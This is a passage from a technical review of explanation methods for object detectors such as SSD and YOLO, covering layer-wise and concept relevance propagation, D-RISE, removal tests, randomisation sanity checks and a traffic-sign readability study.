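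*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) therefore makes five maps per box, one for the class score and one for each coordinate. It uses gradients, which show how a small change to the image would move an edge of the box. LRP fits coordinates less well. If the left edge lies at pixel 200, dividing 200 among the pixels of the image makes little sense. Many detectors instead predict an offset from a preset box, and the sign of the offset has a meaning, such as a shift to the right. But if the preset box already fits the truck exactly, the offset is 0 and basic LRP has nothing to distribute.

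Petsiuk and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods can't explain a missed object because they have no output to start from. However, the detector may have produced a candidate box for the object and then discarded it. When a half-trained detector produced no final detections, Padmanabhan and colleagues explained it using the outputs that detected the object after training. An engineer could do the same for a missed pedestrian, but would have to decide which discarded box to explain.

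### Contrastive relevance for SSD

SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector) predicts classes and offsets from six layers, whose grids range from 38 by 38 cells down to a single cell. In *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019) found that the positive-only rule gave almost the same map for "dog" and "cat" on a photograph of a dog. Sixt and colleagues' convergence theorem explains how this can happen. Gibaru and Nyiri later found the same effect in image classifiers, where every rule they tested except basic LRP ranked the pixels almost identically for the second class as for the first.

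Tsunakawa and colleagues' remedy compares the classes near the output. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had proposed a similar idea for classifiers. The SSD version has three steps:

1. Give the target class a relevance of 1 and send it down one layer with the positive-only rule.
2. Do the same for every other class, and subtract the average of their relevances from the target's.
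3. Send the difference, which can be positive or negative, down to the pixels with the positive-only rule.

Suppose a detector knows three classes and has one hidden unit each for wheels, a cargo bed and a row of windows.

| Class | Wheels | Cargo bed | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bus | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Truck minus the average of car and bus | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

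The last row explains why the detector chose "truck" over the other classes, but not why it found a vehicle at all. The wheels get 0 because their 0.5 for "truck" equals the average of their 0.6 for "car" and 0.4 for "bus", yet covering them might stop the detector from finding the vehicle. The row also adds up to 0, as it must when every class starts with a relevance of 1, so contrastive relevance no longer divides up the score.

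The subtraction doesn't stop the relevances from converging in the layers below. In the earlier five-layer example, where each unit passes 75% of its relevance straight down and 25% across, a contrast of +1 and −1 shrinks to about +0.03 and −0.03. Tsunakawa and colleagues rescale the relevance before drawing the map, which makes a contrast this small visible, so strong colours don't mean that the evidence for the two classes differed much.

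To explain the position of a box, the method starts from one of four offsets: horizontal centre, vertical centre, width or height. If the offset is positive, the method follows the contributions that raised it, and if it is negative, those that lowered it. Positive relevance therefore always means support for the shift the detector made. The method then subtracts the average relevance from the classes, and the rest of the pass is the same as for a class.

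In their conference talk, Tsunakawa and colleagues used the maps to examine a dog that SSD had labelled a sheep and a box that had moved too far left and up. These cases show what an engineer could look for, but the talk includes no removal test to check the maps.

### LRP for YOLO, and two meanings of CRP

YOLO is a family of fast detectors that, like SSD, process the image in one pass. Karasmanoglou, Antonakakis and Zervakis (2022), in *Heatmap-based explanation of YOLOv5 object detection with layer-wise relevance propagation*, adapted LRP to YOLOv5's modular structure and reported meaningful visual explanations, which is evidence of plausibility. The positive-only and gamma rules rely on hidden values that are never negative, but recent versions of YOLOv5 use SiLU, an activation function whose output can be slightly negative.

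A related program, *yolo-heatmaps*, produces plain and contrastive maps for YOLOv8. In its example, the user requests an explanation of "person" without specifying a bounding box. In a street scene with five pedestrians, such a map can't show why the detector misplaced one of them.

*Object detection characteristics in a learning factory environment using YOLOv8* (2025) applies LRP heatmaps to YOLOv8 in a training factory. *DetDSHAP* (2025) adapts DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, to individual YOLOv5 boxes for use on drones.

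CRP has two meanings in this literature. Tsunakawa and colleagues use it for contrastive relevance propagation, as does *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for box detectors. Dreyer and colleagues use it for concept relevance propagation, which attributes a detection to filters inside the network and does not compare classes.

### Splitting a detection into concepts

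Dreyer and colleagues observe that a heatmap for a box detector often resembles the box itself and so adds little information. Their method, L-CRP, treats each filter in a hidden layer as a concept and works as follows:

1. Run LRP from the chosen box back to the hidden layer and add up each filter's relevance over all positions.
2. Keep one filter's relevance, set the others to zero, and continue down to the pixels.
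3. Show image crops in which that filter was most relevant, so that a person can work out what it responds to.

The toy SYN-flood detector illustrates the second step. Basic LRP assigned its three inputs relevances of (6, −4, −1). Keeping only h₁ gives (6, −3, 0), and keeping only h₂ gives (0, −1, −1). The two maps add up to the original and show that packet length counted against the alarm through both h₁ and h₂.

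Naming what a filter detects is less certain than computing its map. In YOLOv6, one filter responded to a wave-like texture in blankets, birds' feathers and the water around boats. An engineer who had seen only the boat images would probably label the filter "water".

To test faithfulness, Dreyer and colleagues switched off the most relevant filters one after another and measured how far the score fell. They call this concept flipping. In the reverse test, they started with every filter off and restored the most relevant first. They used 100 predictions per network and averaged the results over several layers. Higher values in the table are better.

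| Ranking of filters | UNet, road scenes, flipping | YOLOv5, flipping | YOLOv6, flipping | YOLOv6, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.54 | 2.43 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 4.51 | 2.07 | 1.34 | 1.72 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 4.24 | 1.89 | 1.23 | 1.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 1.81 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 1.81 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Activation alone | 2.83 | 1.49 | 0.82 | 1.14 |

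These results favour LRP on both YOLO detectors and are the main quantitative evidence for LRP itself in this setting. On the CityScapes road scenes, the epsilon rule barely beat the plain gradient. On a second segmentation network, Grad-CAM did better than the epsilon rule, by 3.79 to 3.25. The YOLO detectors were trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, so the study did not test LRP on boxes in a dedicated road dataset.

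Two of LRP's original developers took part in the study, and the test suits LRP because it switches filters off and LRP measures contributions relative to zero. The test also checks the ranking of the filters but not the pixel map drawn for each one. Studying the maps would take time, because with the gamma rule on YOLOv6, 18% of the filters accounted for 80% of the relevance, or about 93 filters in a layer of 512.

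### When the map marks the wrong place

A map can mark the object when the decision depends on its surroundings, or mark the surroundings when the decision depends on the object. Let *a* be 1 if an image shows a road sign and *b* be 1 if it shows a roadside, and compare two detectors:

- E = 3·ReLU(a − ReLU(1 − b))
- F = ReLU(a + 2b) − ReLU(2b)

The table shows the positive-only relevances for an image with both a sign and a roadside, and the scores after one of them is removed.

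| Detector | Score | Relevance of sign | Relevance of roadside | Score without sign | Score without roadside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

Detector E misses any sign without a roadside, such as one in the middle of a construction site. Its inner unit responds to a missing roadside, so it is off in this image and gets no relevance, and the map marks only the sign. Basic LRP also fails to show that the detector depends on the roadside. In detector F, the roadside raises and lowers the score by equal amounts, but the positive-only rule counts only the rise. Basic LRP correctly assigns 1 to the sign and 0 to the roadside.

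Petsiuk and colleagues looked for such dependence by covering parts of the image. Their method, D-RISE, masks the image at random, usually 5,000 times, and looks for the candidate box that best matches the original detection:

similarity = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class probabilities × objectness

D-RISE gives high values to image regions that, when visible, tend to produce detections similar to the one being explained. Its maps showed detectors using ski poles to find skis and a tap to find a sink. The similarity score combines the box, class and objectness into one number, so a map can't show which of them changed when the tap was covered. D-RISE is also slow, taking about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3.

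They also used synthetic markers to give a detector a known bias, then checked whether the explanations revealed it. They report that D-RISE did better than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, the baselines from image classification. They did not test LRP.

Dreyer and colleagues used LRP to measure context. A filter's context score is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or mask. Detectors E and F would score 0 and 0.67, and both scores would be misleading. To check the scores, the researchers replaced the background with noise or plain colours and measured how much the filter's relevance changed. This check would show that the scores for both toy detectors are misleading, because relevance would vanish in E and stay the same in F.

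On the real networks, L-CRP's context scores correlated with measured sensitivity to the background at 0.69, compared with 0.25 for Grad-CAM. L-CRP's scores typically differed from the measured sensitivity by 0.16 for YOLOv5 and 0.17 for YOLOv6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from raw activations had a correlation of 0.65 but greatly overestimated the use of context, with typical differences of 0.38 and 0.41. Both L-CRP's scores and the measured sensitivity rely on relevance, so a test that measures the detector's own output would be stronger.

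They ran such a test in a few cases. Their maps suggested that YOLOv6 used features of dogs to recognise frisbees. When they painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog filters lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. The filter result is more specific, because painting over the dog may also have left an unfamiliar patch in the picture. The small size of the drop suggests that the detector relied mainly on other evidence.

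The same test showed that detections of surfboards depended more on people than detections of people did on surfboards. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. A detector could learn a similar shortcut from road scenes, for example if nearly every traffic light in the training data stood at a junction.

### Removal tests for boxes

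Removing pixels can lower a detection's class probability, move its box or make it disappear. Padmanabhan and colleagues tracked seven effects, including class probability, overlap with the original box and changes in its width and height. They measured each effect for pixel deletion and insertion, in two settings. In the single-box setting, they followed the same output throughout. In the realistic setting, they looked for a final detection of the same class whose overlap with the original box exceeded 0.9, and counted the class probability as zero if none remained.

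The study compared guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without smoothing, on SSD, Faster R-CNN and EfficientDet-D0, but did not test LRP. Smoothed guided backpropagation ranked first on SSD and second on the other two detectors, and unsmoothed integrated gradients ranked last on all three. According to the abstract, SSD was explained more faithfully than the other detectors. But according to the introduction, no detector stood out on the overall metrics, and visual inspection favoured EfficientDet-D0.

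Comparing detectors in this way is difficult because they differ in how they handle damaged images. If a detector loses its boxes after a few pixels turn grey, every explanation of it gets a good deletion score, even a random one. Comparing each explanation with a random ranking on the same detector would separate the quality of the explanation from the detector's sensitivity to damage.

For EfficientDet-D0 with guided backpropagation, a map that merged the class and coordinate explanations predicted the loss of class probability better than the class map alone. Explaining only the class score therefore doesn't always give the best map for the class.

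*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) describes a later method, VX-CODE, that accounts for the joint effect of several image patches. VX-CODE finds the patches by inserting or deleting them, whereas LRP never alters the image, so VX-CODE has an advantage in insertion and deletion tests.

### Randomised box detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, a 2023 study by the DExT team, scrambled the weights of the same three detectors and used the same four explanation methods, which don't include LRP. The researchers judged maps of 15 detections by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map still traced edges or marked only the original object. The highest possible score was 7.

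| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Smoothing changed none of these scores. In Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after scrambling. According to the discussion, all the methods pass the weight test, but according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0's explanations pass, so the study's standard for passing is unclear.

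The researchers conclude that the choice of detector matters more than the choice of explanation method. However, they note that guided backpropagation behaves like the plain gradient on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLU units. The plain gradient had already passed this test on classifiers, so the high score may reflect a change in the explanation method rather than a more interpretable detector.

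The label test used an SSD detector trained on sonar images of marine debris with random classes and disturbed boxes. Each of the four methods gave different maps for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE's maps became unintelligible when they scrambled the detector's weights. Neither study shows how much LRP's maps for a box detector depend on the later layers, which is the question the convergence theorem raises.

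### Reading sign pictograms by eye

Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) studied classifiers of cropped sign images in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*. They generated 756,000 images of 24 types of sign in three designs: current Austrian, proposed Austrian and German. They trained 108 networks and found that these generalised poorly to designs absent from their training data. This result comes from measured accuracy and doesn't depend on any explanation.

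They also used explanation methods to see which details of a sign mattered most to the networks, hoping to derive design rules. They describe this part as qualitative. A map that highlights the cab of the truck on a "no trucks" sign doesn't show a designer that a larger cab would be easier to recognise, or even that the network needs the cab.

Their images would allow a direct test because each picture exists in all three designs with the same background, noise and rain, so only the pictogram differs. A researcher could redraw just the cab, measure the change in score, and compare it with the effect of redrawing an equally large detail that the map did not highlight. The same approach could test their assumption that box detectors rely mainly on a sign's shape and overall appearance, which was their reason for leaving those detectors out.
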